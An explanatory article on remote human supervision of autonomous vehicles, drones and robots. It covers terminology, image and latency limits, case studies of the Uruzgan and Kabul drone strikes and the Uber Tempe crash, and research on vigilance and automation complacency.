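# Human monitoring of autonomous systems: what remote supervisors can see, whether they can intervene, and what the work does to them

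## What is remote human supervision of an autonomous system?

In remote human supervision, a machine acts on its own while a person somewhere else watches it, advises it, can command it, or reviews what it recorded. Driverless taxis, delivery robots, drones and some weapons work this way to varying degrees. The machine sends the supervisor a feed of video, sound, sensor data and status messages. The supervisor can send back information, an approval, an order to stop or, in some systems, direct commands to the steering and brakes.

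In an ordinary case, a driverless taxi reaches a pickup area with unusual traffic controls, stops, and sends a control center a request for help with a description of the scene and a proposed plan. A worker there looks through the car's outside cameras and approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage. The car's software then checks the road again and makes the maneuver only if it finds nothing in the way. If that doesn't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone to it. Motional (2026), a robotaxi company, described this case in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven American developers about their remote workers.

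A car can ask for remote help without stopping. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car approaches a construction site with oddly placed cones and sends a remote worker a question about which lane they close. The worker can watch live video, rewind it, and view a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The car keeps driving on its own information while it waits, and Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anybody answers.

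### Five jobs that people confuse

The workers in both cases gave remote assistance, which means they supplied information or advice to a vehicle that continued to drive itself. Remote driving means directly controlling a vehicle's steering, braking and speed from a distance. Continuous monitoring means watching a feed to catch problems that the machine has not reported. Emergency response covers crashes, stranded vehicles and police officers approaching the vehicle. Other people see events only afterward, in recordings they review to work out what happened or to train colleagues.

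Companies organize this work differently. At Waymo, a separate Event Response Team handles collisions, police contact and towing. May Mobility records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts, and Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week.

Terminology for remote operation is inconsistent. A document before a United Nations road-traffic body uses "remote management" for driving, monitoring and assistance together, while a 2022 survey uses it for everything except driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) collects such conflicts and proposes a test for what counts as driving. The test divides driving software into a "sense" stage, which detects and identifies what surrounds the car, a "plan" stage, which chooses a maneuver, path and speed, and an "act" stage, which works the steering, throttle and brakes. Under this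 test, a remote person is assisting if the vehicle uses their input for sensing or planning, and driving if their input goes directly to the act stage.

This test does not depend on the equipment a worker uses or how the company describes the work. A worker might turn a steering wheel to show that the car should go around an object, and this would still be assistance if the software treated the movement as a hint about the object. Tesla wrote that nobody drives its cars remotely in normal operation, but as a last resort its operators can take direct control of a car that is stopped or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. This counts as remote driving even if it is brief and slow. Waymo has a tool for making a stopped car creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, which it has used only in training. Whether this would count as remote driving depends on which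 part of the software receives the command, and Waymo did not specify.

Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as part of remote assisting or driving, not as a separate form of remote operation, because a person can only monitor *for* something. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, instead sorts people by their duties. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* distinguishes six roles, each of which a person can fill on site or remotely.

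| Role | Duty | Remote example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs at least one continuous control, such as steering | Drives a car from a desk |
| Supervisor | Watches all the time and steps in unprompted | Keeps a hand near an emergency stop button |
| Decider | Answers or approves when the machine sends a request | Reports whether a traffic light is red |
| Responder | Handles a crash, a stuck vehicle or another open-ended problem | Works out how to free a stranded car |
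| Standby | Stays alert and ready to take another role | Waits in a call-center pool |
| Maintainer | Diagnoses faults and keeps the machine fit for use | Judges whether a malfunction warning should end a trip |

Koopman gives no separate role to people who review recordings long after the event, although they may see the same deaths and injuries as a responder.

The most important distinction in the table for safety is between the supervisor, who must notice a problem unaided, and the decider, who relies on the software to notice it and request help. If the software misreads the scene, it may never send the request. Most robotaxi staff are deciders. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle, and with about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, they could hardly watch them all.

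Koopman and the industry disagree about whether a decider's answer is a safety matter. The companies say the car remains in charge because it can refuse advice. Waymo has published a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. Koopman replies that a system sure enough to act would not have needed to ask. If the answer changes what the car does, the person had a part in the result; otherwise, the request was a waste of time.

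The companies' argument works better when a remote worker suggests a path, because the car can check the path with its own sensors. It has no comparable check on a worker's answer about the color of a light it could not read. Koopman recounts in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that in January 2024 a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote worker's mistaken command, and a moped rider who had the green light fell.

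### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers say a human is "in the loop" if the machine waits for a person's approval before acting, and "on the loop" if it acts unless a person stops it. Just Security, a law and policy site, adds "out of the loop" for machines whose actions people cannot interrupt.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) uses "in the loop" for weapon systems that engage only targets a human operator has selected. These include some "fire and forget" missiles, so a person can be in the loop when choosing the target but have no further say after launch. In the service's *Defense Primer* (2024), "on the loop" means that operators can monitor an engagement and halt it.

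Neither "in the loop" nor "on the loop" fully describes a robotaxi decider. While a stopped car waits for approval, the worker is in the loop for that one maneuver. Once the car drives off, the worker turns to another request. Nobody is then on the loop, because nobody is watching the car and so nobody can stop it. Zoox likewise wrote that its staff are not "in the loop" until a request arrives.

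DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the idea of the loop has outlived its use in military policy. White House policy still uses the idea, forbidding agencies from using AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The terms are still useful when a writer specifies which action needs approval and whether the person is really watching.

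### The chain behind every intervention

An intervention follows the same steps whatever the person's role. The machine senses its surroundings and transmits part of what it has sensed to a workstation, which displays it. The person notices that something is wrong, understands it, decides what to do and sends a command, and the machine acts on it. Incoming requests alert a decider to much of what the person would otherwise have to notice unprompted.

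The intervention fails if any one of these eight steps fails. If each step succeeded 99 times in 100, independently of the rest, the whole chain would succeed about 92 times in 100. Delays also add up along the chain, and Shi and colleagues describe some that are easy to overlook: the vehicle has to encode its sensor data before sending it, the workstation decodes the data and may rework the picture, and the operator's input goes through similar steps on the way back.

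Remote supervision can fail before a supervisor has a chance to act. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi from the company Cruise had a pedestrian trapped beneath it, and its software misdiagnosed the crash. The car sent an alert to the remote center but, as Koopman stresses, started to pull over without waiting for a reply and dragged the pedestrian along the road, so even a perfectly attentive worker could not have intervened. In Austin, Texas, around the start of March 2026, a Waymo car that could not handle the situation blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. For whatever reason, no remote instruction cleared the road, and a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

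The people supervising an autonomous system need situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. A worker who joins a scene on request starts with very little of it.

Latency is the delay before a signal arrives, and a latency figure means little unless it specifies one way or round trip. Latency is also different from the time a person takes to respond. Waymo's median latency for its US centers is about 150 milliseconds one way, but an exchange takes seconds, including the time the worker needs to read and answer.

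The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue its trip. Designers rely on it for cases where remote supervision fails. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that an unanswered request for help should not make a truck less safe, because the truck would carry out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

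That is a good answer where stopping is harmless, but a stopped car can block an ambulance. Shi and colleagues also point out that when an assistant tells a car it may proceed through a spot where it had detected an object, the software may disregard that object, and the car's collision avoidance is then no longer reliable. They argue that somebody has to keep watching until the maneuver is over.

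### Where the idea came from

Engineers turned to remote supervision partly because of signal delay. Around 1945, operators began to handle radioactive material with mechanical arms that copied their hand movements, and closed-circuit television later let them work from any distance. By 1965, experiments had shown that direct control suffers badly when signals take time to return. Operators could keep a distant arm stable by making a small move, waiting to see the result, and moving again.

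Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped to develop supervisory control. In Sheridan's account, a person gives goals, constraints and plans to a remote computer, which carries them out using its own sensors and reports its progress and difficulties, much as a human subordinate would. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined this approach for underwater search and recovery. Sheridan noted that one station could direct many machines. The number of machines that one person can supervise effectively is now called fan-out.

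Supervisory control eased the problem of delay but left the person with a strange role. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers automate what they can, so the operator inherits "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator also gets less practice, and manual skill fades without use. A formerly expert operator who has been watching a plant run itself may be a novice again when something breaks and the task calls for more skill than usual.

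Knowing what the system is currently doing matters as much. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a robotaxi worker answering a request has seconds to understand the situation.

A person monitoring a computer cannot verify its decisions in real time when it works faster and weighs more factors than they can, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. People also get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or the absence of an alert, without checking for oneself. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* offers a reason for this bias in operators of weapon systems. Armed forces adopt these systems because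 they process information faster and more accurately than people, so an operator who disagrees with one has reason to doubt their own judgment.

Bainbridge based her argument on industrial experience and earlier studies, not an experiment of her own, but one figure from the robotaxi industry fits it. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell to about 6 percent as the software got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. The routine cases went first, as she would have predicted, but Motional gave no breakdown of the rest, so the figure does not show whether the remaining cases are harder. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need people least often, may need the greatest investment in training those people.

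### Terms for what the work does to people

Bainbridge also considered the operator's well-being. She described monitoring without real skill as "very boring but very responsible", and she cited a preliminary 1979 study in which operators of more controllable processes reported less stress and better health. Her operators watched industrial equipment, whereas drone crews and people who review crash footage may watch people die. Research on these workers relies on four terms that people tend to confuse in everyday speech.

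Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a diagnosed condition of intrusive memories, avoidance, low mood and heightened arousal after trauma. A high score on a screening questionnaire justifies a clinical assessment but is not a diagnosis.

Moral injury is a lasting sense of guilt, shame, anger or betrayal after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. It doesn't require fear, so a drone operator in no physical danger can suffer it after a strike that kills a child.

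Secondary traumatic stress means having symptoms like those of PTSD from exposure to other people's trauma, for instance through their recordings or testimony.

Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic stress at work. Long shifts, heavy caseloads and a lack of control can produce it in a remote worker who never sees anyone hurt.

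## What can a remote supervisor see, and what is lost on the way?

A remote supervisor sees only what the machine's cameras capture and the network delivers to a workstation screen, and some information is lost at each step. A picture that looks complete but arrives three seconds late, or leaves out a child just outside the frame, is more dangerous than a visibly blurred one because nothing prompts the supervisor to doubt it.

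### From camera to screen

Information is first lost at the camera. It has a fixed number of pixels, so a wider field of view shows each object in less detail. If a picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, a traffic light 30 centimeters across and 100 meters away is about three pixels wide. Narrowing the view to 30 degrees makes the light about eleven pixels wide, but the viewer no longer sees the cross street.

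A single camera also takes away the depth perception that comes from having two eyes. The viewer has to judge distance from perspective, from which objects block others, and from the apparent size of familiar things. This works for a parked car, because the viewer knows roughly how big cars are, but it works badly for a piece of debris. Wide-angle lenses make nearby objects look farther away than they are. Narrow views cut out the motion at the edges of sight that people use to sense their own speed.

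Uncompressed high-definition video runs to about 1.5 billion bits a second, far more than a mobile connection can reliably upload, so an encoder divides each frame into blocks and discards fine detail. This degrades small, faint objects the most. A film service can buffer several seconds of video to smooth out difficult moments, but a remote driver can't wait that long. *Optimizing traffic signs and lights visibility for the teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* (2024) puts the longest safe delay for the whole control loop at 175 milliseconds, which leaves about 100 milliseconds for the trip from camera to screen.

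Video quality can drop sharply when bandwidth runs short. In *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026), an experiment with robots that steer instruments through blood vessels, operators rated their video on a five-point scale while researchers degraded the connection. Cutting bandwidth from 40 to 30 megabits a second lowered the median rating from 4 to 1, while added delay barely affected it.

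For 14 of the 16 operators, confidence was more closely related to picture quality than to perceived delay. But errors were about equally related to both, and clinicians' completion times were more closely related to delay. An operator with a sharp but late picture may therefore feel more confident than the results justify.

Frame rate matters most for judging movement. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 45 centimeters between frames at 30 frames a second, and more than 3 meters at four frames a second. *Investigation of minimum frame rate for low-latency planetary surface teleoperations* (2017), a study of rover control, cites an experiment in which players of a shooting game performed up to seven times worse at four frames a second than at 30. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) cites another in which operators coped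 with low resolution and reduced color but did much worse below five frames a second.

These results apply better to remote driving than to remote assistance, because faster tasks need higher frame rates. A worker checking whether the light ahead of a stopped car is red could manage with one sharp frame a second. At that rate, the same worker might think a school bus's flashing lights were off, because they could happen to be dark in every frame.

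Networks also lose and delay frames. Encoders usually send a full picture only occasionally and just the changes in between, so one lost packet can spoil every frame until the next full picture. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports that when the network could not send frames as fast as the car produced them, they queued, and each arrived later than the one before. Heavier compression shortened the delays but made the picture worse. If the video freezes on an empty road, it looks just like live video of an empty road unless the workstation displays a warning.

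A driver in the car also senses things that a camera doesn't capture. The driver may hear a siren before the ambulance comes into view, feel the tires slip, or notice a thud under the wheels. Microphones can let a remote supervisor hear the siren, but an ordinary video feed doesn't convey the slip or the thud.

### Raw video and the reconstructed scene

The camera video and the 3D picture that Waymo gives its remote workers fail in different ways.

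To draw a 3D scene, software must detect each object, classify it, estimate its position and size, and place a model of it there. If the software misses a pedestrian, the reconstruction shows empty road. If it misclassifies a person lying down as debris, the worker sees debris. A worker who sees only the reconstruction cannot catch either error, because the software that made the error also drew the scene.

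Raw video is an independent check because workers judge for themselves what it shows. This matters when they must tell a car what color a light is or, in an example from Koopman's *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, whether it may pass a stopped school bus, a judgment that went wrong in Austin. Waymo tests its agents for color blindness and spatial recognition, which makes sense only if their answers depend partly on their own eyesight.

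The reconstruction is still useful because it can include measured distances, which a flat picture lacks, and because laser sensors can detect a pedestrian who is barely visible on camera in the dark. A worker with both views can compare them, and a figure that appears in only one is a reason to stop.

Even "raw" video may be less independent than it looks, because it can be reworked at the workstation, as Shi and colleagues describe. Smoothing or brightening the picture may be harmless, but filling in missing parts would reduce the independence that raw video is supposed to provide.

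### The narrow view from a drone

A drone's camera can zoom in on a person from several kilometers up, but the picture then leaves out nearly everything around them. One member of a US drone unit told investigators that it was like looking "through a soda-straw". Zooming out shows the surroundings again but shrinks people to a few pixels. At night the crew relies on infrared, which shows warm and cool areas in black and white, so they can't see the colors of clothing.

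Video loses quality as networks compress and relay it, so people at different posts may see different versions of the same feed. The geographer Derek Gregory, in his Geographical Imaginations essay *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, writes that such a feed gives close to 20/200 vision even at its highest magnification. A person with 20/200 vision must be 20 feet from something that a person with normal sight can make out at 200 feet.

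### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Gregory's essay reconstructs an airstrike in Afghanistan from the US Army's investigation file. Before dawn, a Special Forces team and Afghan troops were waiting to search the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, for a bomb workshop. Intercepted radio messages suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. The crew of an AC-130 gunship then spotted vehicles with their headlights on, five or six kilometers away.

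A gunship's infrared sensors could not distinguish men from women and children in a convoy of three vehicles, so the gunship's commander asked the crew of a Predator drone to look. The drone's crew worked in Nevada, and analysts called screeners watched its video in Florida. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) reports that American personnel tracked the vehicles for more than four hours. The convoy carried more than 30 people, all civilians.

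The drone's camera was on the leading pickup for most of the night. The pickup's passengers sat in the open back and were all male, while women and children were in the vehicles behind. The main screener testified that usually only the pickup and part of the second vehicle were in the frame, and that when the crew zoomed out at stops, she could see passengers only if they got out. The commander on the ground could not see the video because his team had chosen not to bring a portable receiver. He depended on what the drone's pilot told his air controller by radio.

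Some important information did reach the screen. At 5:36 a.m. the screeners reported at least one child, and two minutes later they reported two. The Predator crew objected. The sensor operator, who controlled the camera, had seen nobody that short, and the pilot told the ground team about two "possible" children. In later radio calls they were described as early teenagers, and then as a single adolescent.

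The crew also interpreted ordinary sights as hostile. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayer, the sensor operator took it as a sign of the Taliban. He took a spot on the infrared image for guns. When the crew saw no weapons, they assumed the passengers had hidden them.

After two American jets flew overhead, the convoy turned west, away from Khod. The Predator crew wondered whether it was circling around to attack from the side. The main screener typed that the vehicles were too far away for that, but nobody passed her assessment to the ground team. At Bagram, a colonel pressed for a strike because he believed the convoy was approaching. He later admitted that he had missed an icon in the corner of the video that showed the direction of movement.

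A military lawyer in Kandahar, Captain Brad Cowan, drew a different conclusion from the same feed. He asked for the distance, which was 12.8 kilometers, and saw no hostile act or intent. He also reasoned that if screeners could recognize a child at such poor resolution, the child must be fairly young. Officers there agreed to have helicopters stop the convoy for a search, but the ground commander did not know of their plan and cleared helicopters to attack the convoy. According to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*, the helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly colored clothing.

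U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) puts the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, found that the Predator crew had ignored or downplayed information suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes the investigation's description of the crew's reporting as "inaccurate and unprofessional". McHale also blamed command posts for failing to analyze the situation and tell the ground commander that the vehicles were no threat. Four officers were reprimanded and two received lesser admonishments.

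Type Investigations (2013) reports that a separate Air Force investigation by General Robert Otto found that the crew's faulty communications had led to adolescents being described as "military aged males". Otto thought the pilot had acted responsibly on the convoy's movements, however, by reporting positions and leaving the commander to interpret them. But as Gregory points out, the commander made his judgment without hearing the screener's.

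The narrow frame and the infrared picture explain why the crew did not see women, but not how the crew interpreted the prayer and the guns or treated the reports of children. Cowan's reading shows that a cautious viewer could reach a better conclusion from the same pictures.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Eleven years later, American forces had many more cameras on a target and still killed 10 civilians. A suicide bomber had attacked Kabul airport on 26 August, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. General Kenneth McKenzie said in a U.S. Central Command (2021) briefing that as many as six Reaper drones were watching a suspected Islamic State compound when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. The drones followed the car for eight hours.

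The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organization. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) and *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) compared the military's interpretations with what Ahmadi had been doing.

| On the video | What the military took it for | What it was |
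|---|---|---|
| Someone collects a bag | Explosives, because the airport bomber had used a similar bag | A laptop belonging to Ahmadi's boss |
| Men load containers into the trunk | Bombs | Most likely water containers |
| The car takes an "erratic route" | An attempt to avoid surveillance | Errands and lifts for colleagues |
| A fireball grows after the missile hits | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank |

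A sharper camera would not have corrected these errors. The operators could see a bag, but no overhead camera could show them what was inside it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, attributed the original mistake to how the intelligence was linked to one particular house and car. The warning itself may have been correct, because rockets hit the airport the next day, and Khan reports that journalists traced them to a different white Toyota.

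McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, because it followed eight hours of observation. But the observers already believed Ahmadi was a bomber, and the extra hours gave them more ordinary actions to misread without testing that belief.

The failure to see the children had more to do with the image. Ahmadi reached his family's courtyard at 4:51 p.m., and the missile struck two minutes later. Savage and colleagues examined about 25 minutes of silent video from two drones. The drone with the better angle into the courtyard recorded grainy black-and-white video, and the other's sharper color video showed little of who was inside. Both filmed from above, which made it hard to judge height, the best clue that a figure is a child. A short, blurry figure appears beside a taller one about two and a half minutes before the explosion.

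CBS News reports that nobody noticed the child at the time. The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* quotes Said as saying that the child was "100 percent not obvious", even to an image analyst. After the strike, analysts went through the footage frame by frame and within three hours concluded that at least three children were dead. The evidence was in the recording, but it was too faint for people watching live just before a strike to notice.

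Another aircraft apparently had a better view. Khan reports that a CIA drone observed children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. The released parts of the military investigation do not mention this sighting.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), Said found no violation of law. He blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias (the tendency to interpret evidence in favor of what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. The teams supporting the strike cell could add context only through a secure chat, much as the Uruzgan screeners had depended on typed messages.

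Said recommended changes to how strike teams check for civilians and share information. He also wanted someone on the team to argue against the prevailing interpretation and, as he told Stars and Stripes (2021), ask "what else could it be?" Such a person would help more with the bag and the containers than any new camera would. Better pictures might have helped with the child, but clearer images of a strike can also be more distressing for its operators.

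### Attempts to improve the view

Having more people watch a feed does not increase what the feed shows. During the Uruzgan mission, the screeners' commander doubled every position on the team, but the camera's field of view remained just as narrow.

Engineers have tried to use the available bandwidth more efficiently. *Optimizing traffic signs and lights visibility for the teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* proposes a method in which the car's computer identifies the parts of an image that matter most for driving, such as signs and traffic lights, and the encoder keeps those parts sharp while compressing the rest more heavily. This is sensible when the computer identifies those parts correctly, but if it fails to recognize a sign, the encoder may blur that sign in the video the human sees, so the video is no longer a fully independent check on the computer.

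Another option is to reduce either the frame rate or the resolution, depending on how much is moving. *Investigation of minimum frame rate for low-latency planetary surface teleoperations* reviews an experiment that dropped frames when little was moving and lowered the resolution when a lot was. This suits driving, but it would have worked badly for the Kabul analysts, who needed to see moving people in fine detail.

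*Adaptive Video Configuration and Bitrate Allocation for Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) cites a long-term study in which wrapping the video around operators on a virtual sphere increased their sense of immersion, but operators who feel present in a scene may still misjudge its distances. A headset lets an operator look around by turning their head, but it cannot restore detail that the encoder has discarded. Added sound could alert a robotaxi worker to a siren, though it would not have helped anyone identify the laptop in Kabul.

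Predictive displays are meant to show how a scene will change before a supervisor's answer takes effect. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a car that sends its supervisor questions, such as whether a gap in traffic is big enough for a left turn. The right answer might change from "go" to "wait" in two seconds. The software predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will be after a given delay, calculates the chance of a collision at each point on a map, and shades the dangerous areas over a view from above. The shading changes as the delay grows.

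In simulated driving, the system cut the collision rate by up to a factor of nine compared with a method that ignored delay. The human delay was simulated too, so the experiment did not show whether real workers would read the shading correctly under pressure. The map also depends on the car's own detections, so it shows no shading around a cyclist the car has missed.

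## Can people stay alert to a system that seldom fails?

Even a sharp, prompt picture is of little use to a supervisor who isn't paying attention when something goes wrong. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War. Besides the vigilance decrement, they have found that people check a machine less when it has been reliable and overlook things they rarely see.

### Mackworth's clock

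*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth simulated the job with a pointer on a large dial. The pointer jumped forward about once a second and, rarely and irregularly, made a double jump, which the volunteer had to report by pressing a button. A session typically lasted two hours. After 30 minutes, people had lost about 10 to 15 percent of their efficiency. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, led the air force to shorten its operators' shifts sharply.

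Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for two hours without mistakes. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth urged volunteers to be especially attentive, but this had no effect. A half-hour break, a telephone call during the session, and feedback on performance each helped.

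Typical early experiments gave people about 30 signals an hour. The supervisor of a mature system may wait days for a real emergency, so these experiments are better evidence that alertness declines than of how much it declines.

### Why reliability makes monitoring worse

Automation complacency is a separate problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* says it occurs when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and performs worse as a result. Experts are susceptible as well as novices.

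Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated the effect in 1993. Their volunteers handled two tasks of a simulated flight by hand while software monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers were also supposed to catch the software's occasional failures. People whose software stayed equally reliable throughout had no reminder to check it, and they caught fewer failures than people whose software alternated between more and less reliable periods.

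*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes another, later experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people doing the task manually. So making a machine fail more often would not restore full attention, and the added failures would do harm.

It is also unclear what happens in the supervisor's mind. One theory is that people's minds wander because they trust a reliable machine. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested this with 16 volunteers and found that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some people stop checking simply because checking has never turned anything up. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators tend to underestimate the chance of failure in systems that fail once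 in 10 million hours of use, a rate at which most of them could work a whole career without seeing a failure.

### Rare targets

People who review recordings can pause and look again, which should protect them from missing a brief signal, but they may still miss rare ones. Radiologists and baggage screeners miss rare targets even though their images stay up until they move on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts their work with vigilance experiments, where the signal soon disappears.

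In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites this result and lists studies that found the same effect with driving hazards and moving images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates for professionals too, as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners.

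Eye tracking partly explains this. When targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also need stronger evidence before they report a target. Both habits save time on the thousands of images without targets.

### Hits and false alarms

Assessing a viewer's performance requires the false alarm rate as well as the miss rate. A hit is a report of a real hazard, and a false alarm is a report when no hazard is present. A viewer who flagged every clip would have a perfect hit rate, but the reports would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish clips with hazards from clips without them.

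Take a hypothetical reviewer of driving clips. One clip in 10,000 shows a hazard. The reviewer catches 95 percent of hazards and wrongly flags 2 percent of safe clips, which sounds excellent. A million clips contain 100 hazards and 999,900 safe clips, so the totals are:

- 95 hits and 5 misses
- 19,998 false alarms

Only about one flag in 210 marks a real hazard. If a colleague needs a minute to check each flag, finding the 95 real hazards takes about 335 hours. A reviewer who learns that nearly all of their flags are false alarms will probably start flagging less, and some real hazards will go unreported.

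Researchers using the same two measures have disagreed about what happens during a long watch. If people become more reluctant to report, hits and false alarms should both fall. If they become worse at telling signals from background, hits should fall without a matching drop in false alarms. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to two experiments published in 1963. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people grew more reluctant to report, although hits didn't fall in their experiment. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that people became worse at telling signals from background. Some early researchers reconciled the findings by proposing that reluctance is the main change when events come slowly, and that the ability to detect signals declines more when they come fast.

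Klein and Feltmate stress that the person may instead have looked away, dozed off or started daydreaming. This also lowers both hits and false alarms, so it can easily be mistaken for a mixture of the other two causes. The difference matters to an employer because encouraging workers to report doubtful cases can help those who hesitate, but not someone who is looking at a phone.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

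At 9:58 p.m. an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board had the car's sensor data and video of the safety driver, and this timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
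|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has detected nothing yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
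| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The company relied on the driver to intervene, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began.

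The driver's phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward where she had put her phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

The driver was sitting behind the wheel with an unobstructed view, so distance was not the cause. A long stretch of monitoring doesn't explain it either, because she had been driving for about 45 minutes and the show had started before she reached the public road. Her experience with the car is more relevant, as she had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car had sounded an alert that its software was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. She could respond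 to an alert, but she failed at the harder task of noticing trouble without one.

The board named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Arizona later prosecuted her. The board also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but seldom reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers. Over 11 months, the company's few checks had identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy.

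In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects to this ranking of causes, arguing that the loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many routine laps and that the term "automation complacency" places the fault in the driver's mind. He has a point about predictability, since the NTSB wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. But the driver chose to stream a show, and a driver whose mind had only wandered might still have seen Herzberg. The other 18 phone users are the best evidence that firing one driver would not have solved Uber's problem.

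### Screens, boredom and remote work

Remote supervisors often divide their attention between several feeds. *Attune* (2026), a paper on a tool for studying robot operators' attention, describes people who spend long periods immersed in camera feeds from delivery and search-and-rescue robots. Poorly designed displays can lead them to look in the wrong place.

Even an alert worker can miss a brief event when there are many feeds to watch. Suppose a worker has 16 feeds and looks at each for one second in turn. The worker has about a 31 percent chance of looking at the right feed during an event that lasts four seconds. Sudden movement on a neighboring screen may catch the worker's eye, which improves the odds, but a pedestrian standing still in front of a robot won't.

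People can be inattentive without feeling sleepy. Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, followed the eight safety operators of a small driverless bus service in Linköping, Sweden. Over two months, the operators rated themselves sleepy on only about 1 percent of shifts. But when they wore eye-tracking glasses during one shift, they failed to look left 21 percent of the times the researchers judged it necessary, right 38 percent and behind 58 percent.

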